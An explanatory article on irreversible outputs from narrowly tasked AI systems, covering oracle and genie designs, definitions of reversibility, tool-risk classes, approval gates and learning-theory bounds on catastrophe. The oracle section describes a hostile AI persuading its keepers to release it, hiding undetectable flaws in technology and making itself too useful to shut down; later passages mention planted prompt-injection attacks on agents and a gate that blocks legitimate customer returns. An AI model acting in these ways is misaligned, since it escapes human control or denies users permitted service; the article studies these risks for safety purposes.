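# Irreversible single outputs from task-limited AI systems

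## Task-limited AI and the question about single outputs

A task-limited AI is a system that carries out one bounded request at a time and then stops. It has no standing authority to pursue goals of its own. Its output is whatever it produces or does in that one step, which can be a translated contract, a design for a molecule, a computer program, a bank transfer or the movement of a robot arm. Because the task is small and the system then halts, a person or a second program can often inspect the output before it takes effect. Writers on AI safety have long considered such arrangements as a way to get useful work from a powerful machine without letting it act freely.

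An output is irreversible if, once someone has used it, no available actor can undo its harmful effects or adequately compensate for them. Money sent to a thief may be unrecoverable by the next morning, and a published recipe for a poison stays on hard drives that no one can trace. Irreversibility comes in degrees, which take some care to measure. A system that never disobeyed an instruction and never ran for longer than a minute could still produce an irreversible output.

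### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary for limited systems goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more capable than people, sorts such machines by how they handle requests. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts without waiting for commands, and its objectives may stretch over very long periods. Bostrom describes it as having an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" (quoted in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 10*, a 2020 blog digest of the chapter).

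Despite their grand names, oracles, genies and sovereigns can be ordinary systems. In *Superintelligence 15*, her guide to the chapter for a weekly reading group, Katja Grace (2014) notes that Bostrom counts calculators as oracles that are superhuman within a narrow field. A member of the group proposed industrial robots as everyday genies and automated trading systems as everyday sovereigns. Grace adds that an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would still be a sovereign, because it would act on its own account. A commentary in Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, as an oracle, and OpenAI's Custom GPTs of November 2023, which can be linked to actions, as genies.

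By Grace's summary, Bostrom held that oracles, genies and sovereigns could each more or less imitate the others, so they don't differ in what they can ultimately achieve. For example, an oracle that writes a detailed plan for a factory has done much of a genie's work, and a genie told to run the factory as it thinks best is close to being a sovereign. They differ in how they are controlled. An oracle can do its job with almost no access to the world, while a genie needs some. Bostrom therefore thought the genie looked more dangerous than the oracle, and suggested that anyone planning to confine a genie tightly might do better to withhold the access and ask for blueprints instead of actions. A person then has to act on the blueprint before it takes effect.

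He did not think this settled which kind is safest. An oracle gives great power to whoever operates it, and the operator may have bad intentions. A sovereign might offer some protection against such an operator, but the machine would have much more freedom.

Grace found it more useful to place the kinds on two scales, one for how far a system acts on its own preferences and one for how much continuing say people have in what it does. A task-limited AI is by definition at the high end of the second scale. Its place on the first is unsettled, and some writers doubt that a capable oracle could be at the bottom. Grace quotes an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, to people who suppose that a question-answering machine needs no goals. He argued that to find a good answer among all the possible ones, the machine must choose which evidence to gather and which lines of thought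 to follow, and that choosing well requires goals. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an older post on the same theme, calls a powerful optimiser with alien values "a very scary thing" even if its only goal is to answer questions. On this view, giving a machine a narrow task limits what it may do but doesn't determine its goals.

### Task-directed AGI

Yudkowsky himself was interested in something close to the genie. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment that reports his views, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability or more) that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. An order is limited if the system can finish it with bounded effort and resources, within some region of space and time, and if further effort doesn't keep raising the system's score. For example, a system told to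 paint one car pink would stop after painting it, rather than cover the universe in pink cars to be surer of having succeeded.

The article gives several reasons why such a system might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, most of them conditional. The system can ask its user questions before and during the task, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, but limiting the system's power raises safety problems that must also be solved. Its designers also have less to specify. Explaining "cure cancer" to a machine, including everything that must not happen to the patients, is hard but probably simpler than explaining all of human value. Arbital describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

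The article names moral hazard as the disadvantage. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, but the users of a machine that takes orders face it for as long as they have the machine. Yudkowsky also advised people to think through the sovereign first and list everything that could go wrong, because anyone who starts with the order-taking machine may drop problems from the list too early.

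In the discussion under the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that taking orders and asking questions would make an AI much safer. He compared the genie with an agent that predicts what its user would say and asks only now and then. He thought the genie's only advantage was that it made no prediction errors, and that this had a serious drawback, because a person would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. He expected most prediction errors to be harmless, with the machine "transiently" doing something its users didn't quite want. The article's defender replied that a conservative machine that minimises side effects and reports the large ones for checking still looked much easier to build than a sovereign, and put the probability of this above one half.

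### The preview

A genie might also describe what it is going to do before it does it, a feature Bostrom's readers know as the preview. According to the blog digest, the user gives a command, the genie presents a prediction of the likely outcome, and it begins only after the user confirms. Both the digest and Grace's summary extend the feature to sovereigns, so you can't tell how much authority a system has from whether it offers a preview.

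A genie's preview lets the user refuse an action based on a forecast of what the action will do. That forecast may be wrong or incomplete, whereas an oracle's user can read the output itself. The procedure also ends once the user confirms the action, and it includes no step for reversing it.

Grace raised a further doubt of her own, separate from her summary of Bostrom. A genie might try hard to serve its user but subtly misunderstand the user's values. Its plan would have too many consequences to describe in a short conversation, so it would have to summarise. To warn the user, it would have to mention the exact detail that spoils the plan, but it would not know that this detail matters. Grace concluded that a preview helps mainly when the machine knows of a feature that could bother the user but is unsure whether it does. Her point applies to mistakes about what people want and has little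 bearing on plainly visible faults, such as a wrong account number. People have long disputed how much inspection can catch in general.

### A draft letter and a posted letter

These proposals mix two protections worth distinguishing. In a check before use, a person or program inspects an output before it takes effect. Correction afterwards means noticing a bad effect once it has begun, then stopping it, repairing the damage or retraining the system that caused it.

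Suppose someone asks an AI to write an angry letter to her landlord. Before she posts it, she can reread it, cut a paragraph or throw it away. If she posts it and it contains a false accusation, she can apologize, which may help, but the landlord has already read the accusation. She could check the letter before use but could not correct it afterwards. Posting the letter doesn't change its text, so reading the text alone would not show which protection was still available.

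An output that nobody checks can still do little harm if it can be reversed. For example, an office manager might send an AI-written order for printer paper without reading it, discover the next day that it asks for four hundred boxes, and cancel by phone before the supplier has loaded the van.

A preview lets people check an output only before it is used. The machine that the article's defender had in mind in the Arbital discussion also allows correction afterwards. It describes its plan and the probable consequences for people to check, it acts, and then the people "observe the results and file more requests". This later correction works only if the results can still be corrected. Christiano's calm about prediction errors also depended on it, since an error is transient only if somebody can end it. *From Superintelligence*, an unsigned set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, mentions that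 a genie's work can be made easier to correct by breaking a large change into stages and reviewing the result after each. This often keeps the harm from any one stage small, although a single stage can itself be irreversible.

### An early warning about answers

An oracle seems to need these protections least, because it produces only answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this design. They warned in a single remark that the answers themselves might be dangerous, and in another that owners could use an oracle for selfish or destructive ends.

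A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, discusses in more detail what a hostile oracle could do through text alone. It could persuade its keepers to give it more access, supply brilliant technology with a hidden "poison pill" that no inspector would detect, or become so useful that nobody dared to switch it off. As evidence that an oracle could persuade its keepers, the paper cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and, in three of five attempts, persuaded the person guarding it to let him out, though the guard stood to win ten dollars by refusing. Five games with a human playing the AI are weak evidence about machines, but they do show that some people can be persuaded in conversation even when they know they are supposed to refuse.

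An answer can also be dangerous when the oracle is not hostile. A truthful and correct reply to a question about a pathogen may cause harm because of who reads it. Deception and misuse call for different defences, but either can result from one message by a system that has done nothing except reply.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* judges oracles strictly safer than general AIs and recommends further precautions. People could restrict the machine to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow any attempt at manipulation. They could also reset it after every run to keep it from starting certain long-term plans. An oracle restricted in these ways is very nearly a task-limited AI, but resetting it does nothing about an answer it has already given.

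### A non-agentic design, and the question

Interest in question-answering systems has revived as companies have turned to agents, which plan and act over many steps. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", a system built to explain the world rather than act in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, attaching probabilities to its answers. The older oracle papers were mostly about how to confine a machine that might have dangerous goals. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent such goals from forming, for instance by using a fixed training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world.

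In their proposal, the Scientist AI would also check actions suggested by other AI agents. It would estimate the probability of various harms and block an action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had chosen. Bengio and colleagues call the design trustworthy and safe by construction, and argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. They are arguing for a research plan, without equations, and do not report on a finished system.

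Bengio and colleagues write about irreversible harm, but the harm they mean is loss of human control over agents. A bad answer from a machine that follows instructions involves no loss of control. The operator asked for it, received it and used it, and could have switched the machine off at any point without changing what followed. Suppose that a system has a small scope of authority, meaning that it may decide or do very little without approval, and that someone inspects each output before use. What danger is left, and does it arise because some outputs cannot be taken back?

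## What makes an output irreversible and how this is measured

Whether an output can be taken back depends on what it changed and what people can still do about it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for exact restoration, which means returning things precisely to their earlier state. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full earlier state. Whoever acted must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

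They wrote these conditions for AI agents that use tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) defines a tool as a function that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself, such as a file or a mailbox. An agent may make hundreds of calls in a session, but a single call is about the size of a task-limited AI's output, so the conditions apply to both.

### How restoration fails

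Suppose a program sets an office thermostat to 18 degrees. Anyone can turn it up again, but to restore the earlier setting they need to know what it was.

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions leading to a goal, have a precise definition that covers this case. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. Taking action a in state s produces the state

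a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old facts minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if one fixed sequence of further actions, π, leads back from every state in S where the action is possible. In symbols, π[a[s]] = s. The sequence π is the action's reverse plan.

Switching off a lamp passes this test. It is possible only when the lamp is on, so switching the lamp on again always restores the earlier state. Setting the thermostat to 18 fails, because the earlier setting could have been 16 or 21, and no fixed sequence of actions restores both. Someone who noted the old setting can still choose the right sequence. The answer also depends on S. If the office always keeps the thermostat at 21 in winter, turning it back to 21 undoes the change then, even without a note.

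Even in these tidy models, it is hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Faber and colleagues report that the problem is NP-complete when S contains every possible state and the reverse plan has to be reasonably short. No known method solves all large problems of this type quickly. Restricting S to the states that matter probably makes the problem harder.

Sometimes a record exists but is incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi tested the usual way of undoing a commit in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. They had provisionally labelled the commit as restorable, and in ordinary cases the undo restored everything they measured. But when the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge had been under way.

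The actor may also lack the authority to undo a change. Suppose an AI assistant removes an employee's access to a shared folder, and only an administrator can grant it again. Even with a complete log of the old permissions, the assistant would need the administrator to restore them.

A backup doesn't help once outsiders have seen the change. A company can delete a public post within a minute and restore its web page exactly, but some people may already have read the post. In a planner's model, "the landlord has read the letter" would be a fact that no available action deletes. A model that omitted this fact might class posting the letter as reversible, provided somebody could fetch the paper back, because the classification depends on which facts the model includes.

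### Restoration and compensation

Compensation makes up for a loss by other means but leaves the original effect in place. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate ordinary software, gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. If the notification gave the wrong time for a meeting, the recipients now know it was wrong, but they have still read it, and one of them may already have cancelled another appointment because of it. Under the proposal, software would openly mark such effects when it offers to undo a task, to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

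Waghmare and Sufi found that creating and then deleting one type of table in SQLite, a small database program, left behind an empty internal list. They count this as compensation because the remaining difference is small and the owner can accept it. They also warn that the existence of a refund or a delete command doesn't show that all the consequences are limited. For example, an airline can refund a ticket it cancelled by mistake, but the passenger may have missed a funeral.

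*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would be too burdensome. Irreversibility is therefore partly a judgement about how much burden is too much. Two people can agree on every fact about a mistake but disagree about whether it is irreversible, because they disagree about what compensation would be adequate.

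### Who acts, what they saved and how long they have

An event that one actor can't undo may be only a small nuisance to another. When researchers train a robot by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error, they usually reset its surroundings after each attempt. Without resets, the robot can get into a state it can't leave, for instance by knocking the object it is practising with onto the floor, even though a person could easily pick it up.

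*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method that lets such a learner call a person for help. The person puts everything back and labels the states in the recording as reversible or irreversible. This takes few labels, because once the learner is in an irreversible state, it stays in one. The person can label the middle state of the recording, then the middle state of the half that contains the change, and so on. Finding the first irreversible state among a thousand takes about ten labels. These states are irreversible for the learner but not for the person, who can pick the object up. An output is irreversible in the full sense only if no available actor can undo it.

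Equipment can also affect whether an output is reversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) simulated a robot arm moving a cube on a table. The share of test runs in which the cube ended up out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the target moved closer to the edge. With a shelf added just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the cube left the table as often as before but never ended up permanently out of reach.

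A simulator lets researchers test recoverability. Shaik and Venkataraman's program saves the simulated state, tries ways back from it, then reloads the saved state and continues the run. They labelled 44.9 million recorded steps this way, 28.3% of them as irreversible. They had built the scenes to contain traps, so the figure doesn't measure how often real robots get stuck. They call their labels conservative, but a search that finds no way back doesn't prove that none exists. They also acknowledge that nobody can save and reload a real robot's surroundings.

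Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, looked for signs of irreversibility in recordings alone by training a program to put events in chronological order. If two events always come in the same order, as a whole glass always precedes a broken one, something irreversible probably happened between them. The method works without labels, but Shaik and Venkataraman point out that it can't show whether anyone is able to retrieve an object lying on the floor, because the object looks the same from one moment to the next. *Learning to Undo* (2025) lists other weaknesses, including a fixed time window that misses slower ways to return to an earlier state, and adds an explicit step for rolling back a bad move. When Shaik and Venkataraman tested that method, it got stuck more often as the traps grew, as did the other methods that worked without resets.

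The recovery window is the time during which someone can still undo an output after it takes effect, and it may be very short. In one set of tests, Shaik and Venkataraman's detector predicted falls from the table almost perfectly, scoring 0.976 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But with the target near the edge, the arm lost the cube in 95% of runs with or without the detector's help. The cube was already sliding and the arm couldn't reach around to block it, so it was too late to prevent the loss even while the cube was still on the table.

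In an office, the window often depends on what a program has saved. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A rich-text editor, the type with buttons for bold and italics, came back empty in all three. When the page had saved the text on the computer after every keystroke, the whole draft came back in every browser. They caution that the browsers ran under different conditions, so the differences may not be due to the browsers.

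The same tool closed the tab in every test, but the loss ranged from nothing to everything. *Revisable by Design* gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 and treats it as fixed by the task's tools and known before the task begins. These results count against that claim, because knowing the ratio in advance would also require knowing which editor the page used and what it had saved.

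*Revisable by Design* distinguishes an agent's own context, which the operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the outside world, which the operator can reverse only in part. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of these mechanisms correct a stored fact, and others undo a half-finished task. Even fewer reverse a completed outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion. A task-limited AI has little memory to correct, so the outside effect is nearly all that matters.

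### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

Even when everything needed to restore an earlier state is available, restoring it can do new damage. Suppose an AI edits one paragraph of a shared report by mistake at ten o'clock, and a colleague improves another paragraph at eleven. At noon someone notices the mistake and restores the copy saved before ten. The file is now exactly as it was before the AI's edit, but the colleague's improvement has been lost.

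Waghmare and Sufi used four small text files to test three ways of undoing an AI's mistaken edit after a colleague had also changed the file. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's change every time. A program that restored a file only if nobody had edited it since the AI did kept the colleague's work, but it also left the mistake. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the AI's version and the current version, removed the AI's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to sort out.

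The same pattern appeared in a database. A program created a table, and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the row. A test that only compared the database with its starting state would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

A mistaken change can therefore become unrecoverable even if no deadline has passed. It gets harder to reverse cleanly with each hour that other people spend building on it, even if the backup is kept for years. The tests were small and staged, with the edits made one after another, and they don't show how often this happens in real offices.

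### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that change nothing to R4 for irreversible ones. A call takes the class of its most serious effect, and a call that the system doesn't recognise goes into R4. They also drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to agents.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example from the draft labels | Tools |
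|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | Reading from a database | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | Committing a change in Git | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Creating a database table | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Closing a browser tab | 39 |
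| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act without approval | Running a general command that changes a database | 115 |

The 115 tools in R4 make up 21.5% of the total, but a given use of them isn't necessarily irreversible. A tool's basic label reflects the broadest effect it can have, and special rules may give a harmless use a lower class. For the database command in R4, the researchers saved the old values in advance and could then write them back. R3 includes cases that a person could repair, so an R3 output isn't fully irreversible if a capable and willing administrator is available.

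To check the draft labels, one of the two authors reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases (51%), were more severe in 67 and less severe in six. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, the reviewer left only one in that class. This was a weak test of agreement because the reviewer had helped to write the scheme and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so independent reviewers might have agreed more or less often. The disagreements do show that the labels depend heavily on assumptions, such as whether some outsider might have noticed a change.

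Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs by agents built on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where a gate using their classes would have paused to ask a person. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their gate would have asked for approval of that action in all 29. A gate with a simpler rule, asking before all actions that write but not before those that only read, would have asked in 18.

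All 11 extra cases came from Waghmare and Sufi's decision not to treat fetching a web page as ordinary reading. The request goes to someone else's computer and can carry private information, so their gate treats it as a possible leak once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. When they treated web requests as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18. The comparison is good evidence for watching outgoing requests, but much weaker evidence for the five classes as a whole.

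The finer classes also did not bring the hoped-for drop in interruptions. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, both about 1.6 times per run. Because this was a replay, nobody knows whether people would have refused the harmful actions if asked.

### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score, whereas Waghmare and Sufi use classes. Before an agent changes anything, the paper's program, also named POLAR, looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. It relies on a table, written by hand for each field of work, that lists which steps can undo which changes. Each entry has a confidence weight between 0 and 1.

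A step with an exact undo scores its full weight. If the undo works only under some condition, the step scores its weight when the condition holds and zero otherwise. If someone can only compensate for a step, not undo it, the step loses part of its score. For example, a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 would give 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Steps that use up something irreplaceable or send something outside the system score zero. A plan's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, and the version that Kang and colleagues tested rejects any plan that scores below 0.80.

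In an invented example, with scores similar in size to those recorded, an airline's booking agent plans to add a suitcase to a reservation (0.990) and change a flight for a small fee (0.855). The plan takes the lowest score of its steps, 0.855, so it goes ahead. If the agent adds a third step, emailing the passenger a travel certificate, that step scores zero because an email goes outside the system. The whole plan then scores zero, and the gate blocks it.

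Averaging the scores would let enough safe steps offset an irreversible one. The three steps average 0.615, which is also below the threshold, but seven more steps with perfect scores would raise the average to 0.885 and the email would be sent. Using the minimum prevents this, but it doesn't account for losses that add up across steps. Twenty flight changes that score 0.810 each would pass together, even if the total fees were more than the passenger could afford. POLAR does add up the losses, but only to choose among ways back that have already passed.

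The threshold also matters a lot in some fields. In one logged run, 36.6% of the airline decisions had at least one option scoring 0.80 or more. At a threshold of 0.85, the share would have been 17.6%. Kang and colleagues don't claim that 0.80 is the best value.

They tested the gate with six AI models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, for 18 combinations in all. With the gate, average task reward, a measure of how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight combinations. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the shop agents did worse, and one lost 0.24 points. In the shop, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, even though both are legitimate customer requests.

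Even the gains may owe little to the search for a way to undo each change. In a separate test on one airline agent, the researchers removed every entry from the table except exact undos. The airline table has none, so the gate refused nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 with the full table. This may be because weak agents make many wrong changes, and refusing almost everything prevents some of them.

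Reward doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 decisions that the gate blocked as harmful or harmless, so the study can't show how many accidents the gate prevented. POLAR does record a reason for each refusal, which a person can inspect and dispute.

### How often AI systems take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best-known estimate from actual use. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface. Privacy rules kept the company's researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, rate each one in context.

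By Claude's ratings, 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. When the researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand, the ratings sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, so the researchers treat their estimates of involvement as upper limits.

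These percentages should not be combined, because the 73% covers all calls and Anthropic gives no separate figure for the irreversible ones. People may take more care with an email to a customer than with a file search, or they may let routine emails go out unread. The 0.8% also doesn't measure danger, since most emails to customers are harmless.

The study covers one provider, and Claude judged each call in isolation, so a call that looks reversible may be one step in an irreversible sequence. Some calls may have been simulated. The researchers couldn't tell whether financial trades really took place, and they believe many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Agents that work in many small steps also contribute more calls to the sample. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and this probably lowers the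 irreversible share.

Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of tool calls, while the 21.5% that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4 is a share of tools, so the two figures can differ without conflicting. For example, an office assistant might have five tools, which search, read files, list folders, edit drafts and send email. Only sending email is irreversible, so 20% of its tools are irreversible. If it makes 1,000 calls in a week and eight of them send an email, 0.8% of its calls are irreversible. The share of tools counts each tool equally, however often it is used.

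The figures also rest on different judgements. Waghmare and Sufi labelled each tool by the broadest effect it could have, while Claude rated what each particular call seemed to do. A command that can delete a whole database would count as irreversible in their list, even though a call in Anthropic's data might use it only to correct a misspelt name.

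## Why learning from mistakes fails when a mistake cannot be undone

Engineers usually reduce an AI system's mistakes by collecting examples of them and retraining the system. This works well for a program that sorts invoices. If it files an electricity bill under travel expenses, somebody moves the bill, and the retrained program does better next month. But retraining changes only later outputs. Even if fewer than one output in a hundred is irreversible, a busy system may produce thousands of these while it is still learning.

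Learning theory, the mathematics of how programs improve with experience, describes the conditions under which learning from mistakes works. Its guarantees usually assume that mistakes can be undone, which doesn't hold when outputs are irreversible.

### Regret

Regret is the gap between what a learner achieves and what a good reference policy would have achieved, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If a program misfiles 60 of its first thousand invoices, and the best available policy would have misfiled 10, the program's regret is 50.

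Under standard guarantees, total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, often roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. Total regret might then be 10 after 100 decisions, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million, while the average per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this standard allows any number of mistakes, however severe, provided the average regret goes to zero. A regret of 1,000 can come from a thousand misfiled bills or from one mistake a thousand times as bad. Most of these learning methods in effect try every possible action, which would be dangerous in a surgical robot. They avoid disaster only because their models rule it out. Some models assume that actions have no lasting effect on the learner's surroundings. Others assume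 that the learner can always get back to where it was, or that somebody resets everything after each attempt.

### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano turned this assumption into a definition. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. The definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

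Christiano assumed that single decisions hardly matter in order to divide a large problem into parts. He didn't claim that the world is like this. Under this assumption, engineers can train a system on the situations it meets, without having to foresee the tricky ones, and the main remaining difficulty is finding a good training objective. Preventing catastrophes is then a separate problem. He also thought that low-stakes systems could do great harm in many small steps.

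His target is for the system to do almost as well as an aligned one, meaning one that does what its users want. The shortfall over all decisions should be at most of the order of

ρk√T.

Here ρ is the most damage that one decision can do, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. T is the total number of decisions, and k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The system can therefore do at most ρk damage during that delay.

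Suppose a system answers customers' emails. A bad answer costs at most one dollar (ρ = 1), retraining takes effect after 100 emails (k = 100), and the system answers a million emails (T = 1,000,000). If the constant factor hidden by "of the order of" is taken as 1, the bound is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 dollars, or ten cents per email. After 100 million emails, the bound is a million dollars, or only one cent per email.

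If a single email can lose everything at stake, say a million dollars, then with the same delay and the same million emails the bound becomes 1,000,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 billion dollars. This is a hundred thousand times more than there is to lose, so a company ruined by its first email would still be within the bound. Faster retraining doesn't help, because even with k = 1 and a single decision, the bound equals ρ, the full amount at stake.

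The definition of a task-limited AI does not require ρ to be small. A system that writes one email and stops has a narrow task, but the harm from a bad email depends on what it contains and who acts on it.

Even in low-stakes settings, the bound may not hold. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this type for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a model by many small adjustments, but only for convex problems, where the learner can't get stuck on an answer that beats similar ones but isn't the best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano argued informally that neural networks should behave similarly, but acknowledged that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, because some effects stay unknown for years.

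### When the payoffs multiply

Plaut and colleagues replaced the usual payoff with the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to the end of civilisation.

When a mistake cannot be undone, the payoffs from each step have to be multiplied. A learner with a 0.9 chance of getting safely through each of two steps has a 0.81 chance of getting through both. With ordinary payoffs, 999 perfect steps and one complete failure still average 0.999. When the payoffs are multiplied, the one failure makes the result zero.

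A learner can improve steadily and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Suppose its risk of catastrophe at step t is 0.001/√t, which starts at one in a thousand and falls towards zero. The risks up to step T add up to about 0.002√T, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe through step T is about e^(−0.002√T), which approaches zero as T grows.

| Steps taken | Risk at the latest step | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
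|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 98% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 13.5% |
| 4,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | about 1.8% |

Over the first million steps, the average risk is two in a million per step, and it is still falling. By the usual standard this is an excellent learner, yet it will probably have caused a catastrophe by the millionth step. If its risk had fallen faster, as 0.001/t², the total risk over all steps would never have exceeded about 0.0016, and the learner would have had a better than 99.8% chance of never causing a catastrophe.

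For this reason Plaut and colleagues ask for more than a falling average. They want the total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with a trusted reference, to go to zero as the planned number of steps grows. The total can't shrink during a run, but it can be smaller for a longer run, because a learner that knows it will face a million decisions can be more cautious from the first one than a learner that will face a hundred.

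### Asking a mentor

A learner can't discover which actions are catastrophic by trying them, so Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor. At each step the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does that. It never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

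If m₁, m₂ and so on are the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the learner's, then

regret = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T).

The learner should bring this regret to zero while asking about a smaller and smaller share of its decisions.

In general, a learner can't both ask its mentor for help only rarely and avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

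To illustrate the environment used in the proof, suppose a learner will face a million situations, each a random point on a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern. A learner that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It will guess wrongly about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Although each risk is small, the learner's chance of getting through the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

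The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any real task matches it. It does rule out a method that is safe on every task and hardly ever asks for help.

Plaut and colleagues also have a positive result, which needs several assumptions. One is local generalization: what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Writing s(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there, the condition is

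|s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

for some fixed number L. The line with 10,000 sections already meets this condition, so it isn't enough by itself.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a class of policies that the learner knows, and this class can't be too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the rule "operate if the spot on the X-ray is wider than some cut-off" has a VC dimension of 1. For one spot, the rule can give either answer, depending on the cut-off, but for two spots of different widths, no cut-off gives a yes for the narrower and a no for the wider. In the environment with 10,000 sections, the mentor could follow any pattern, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and the proof lets this number grow without limit.

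A finite VC dimension suffices if the situations are spread out enough that an adversary can't keep choosing the exact points where the learner is weakest. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, suffices even when the adversary can choose those points. The cut-off rule doesn't meet this requirement because its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

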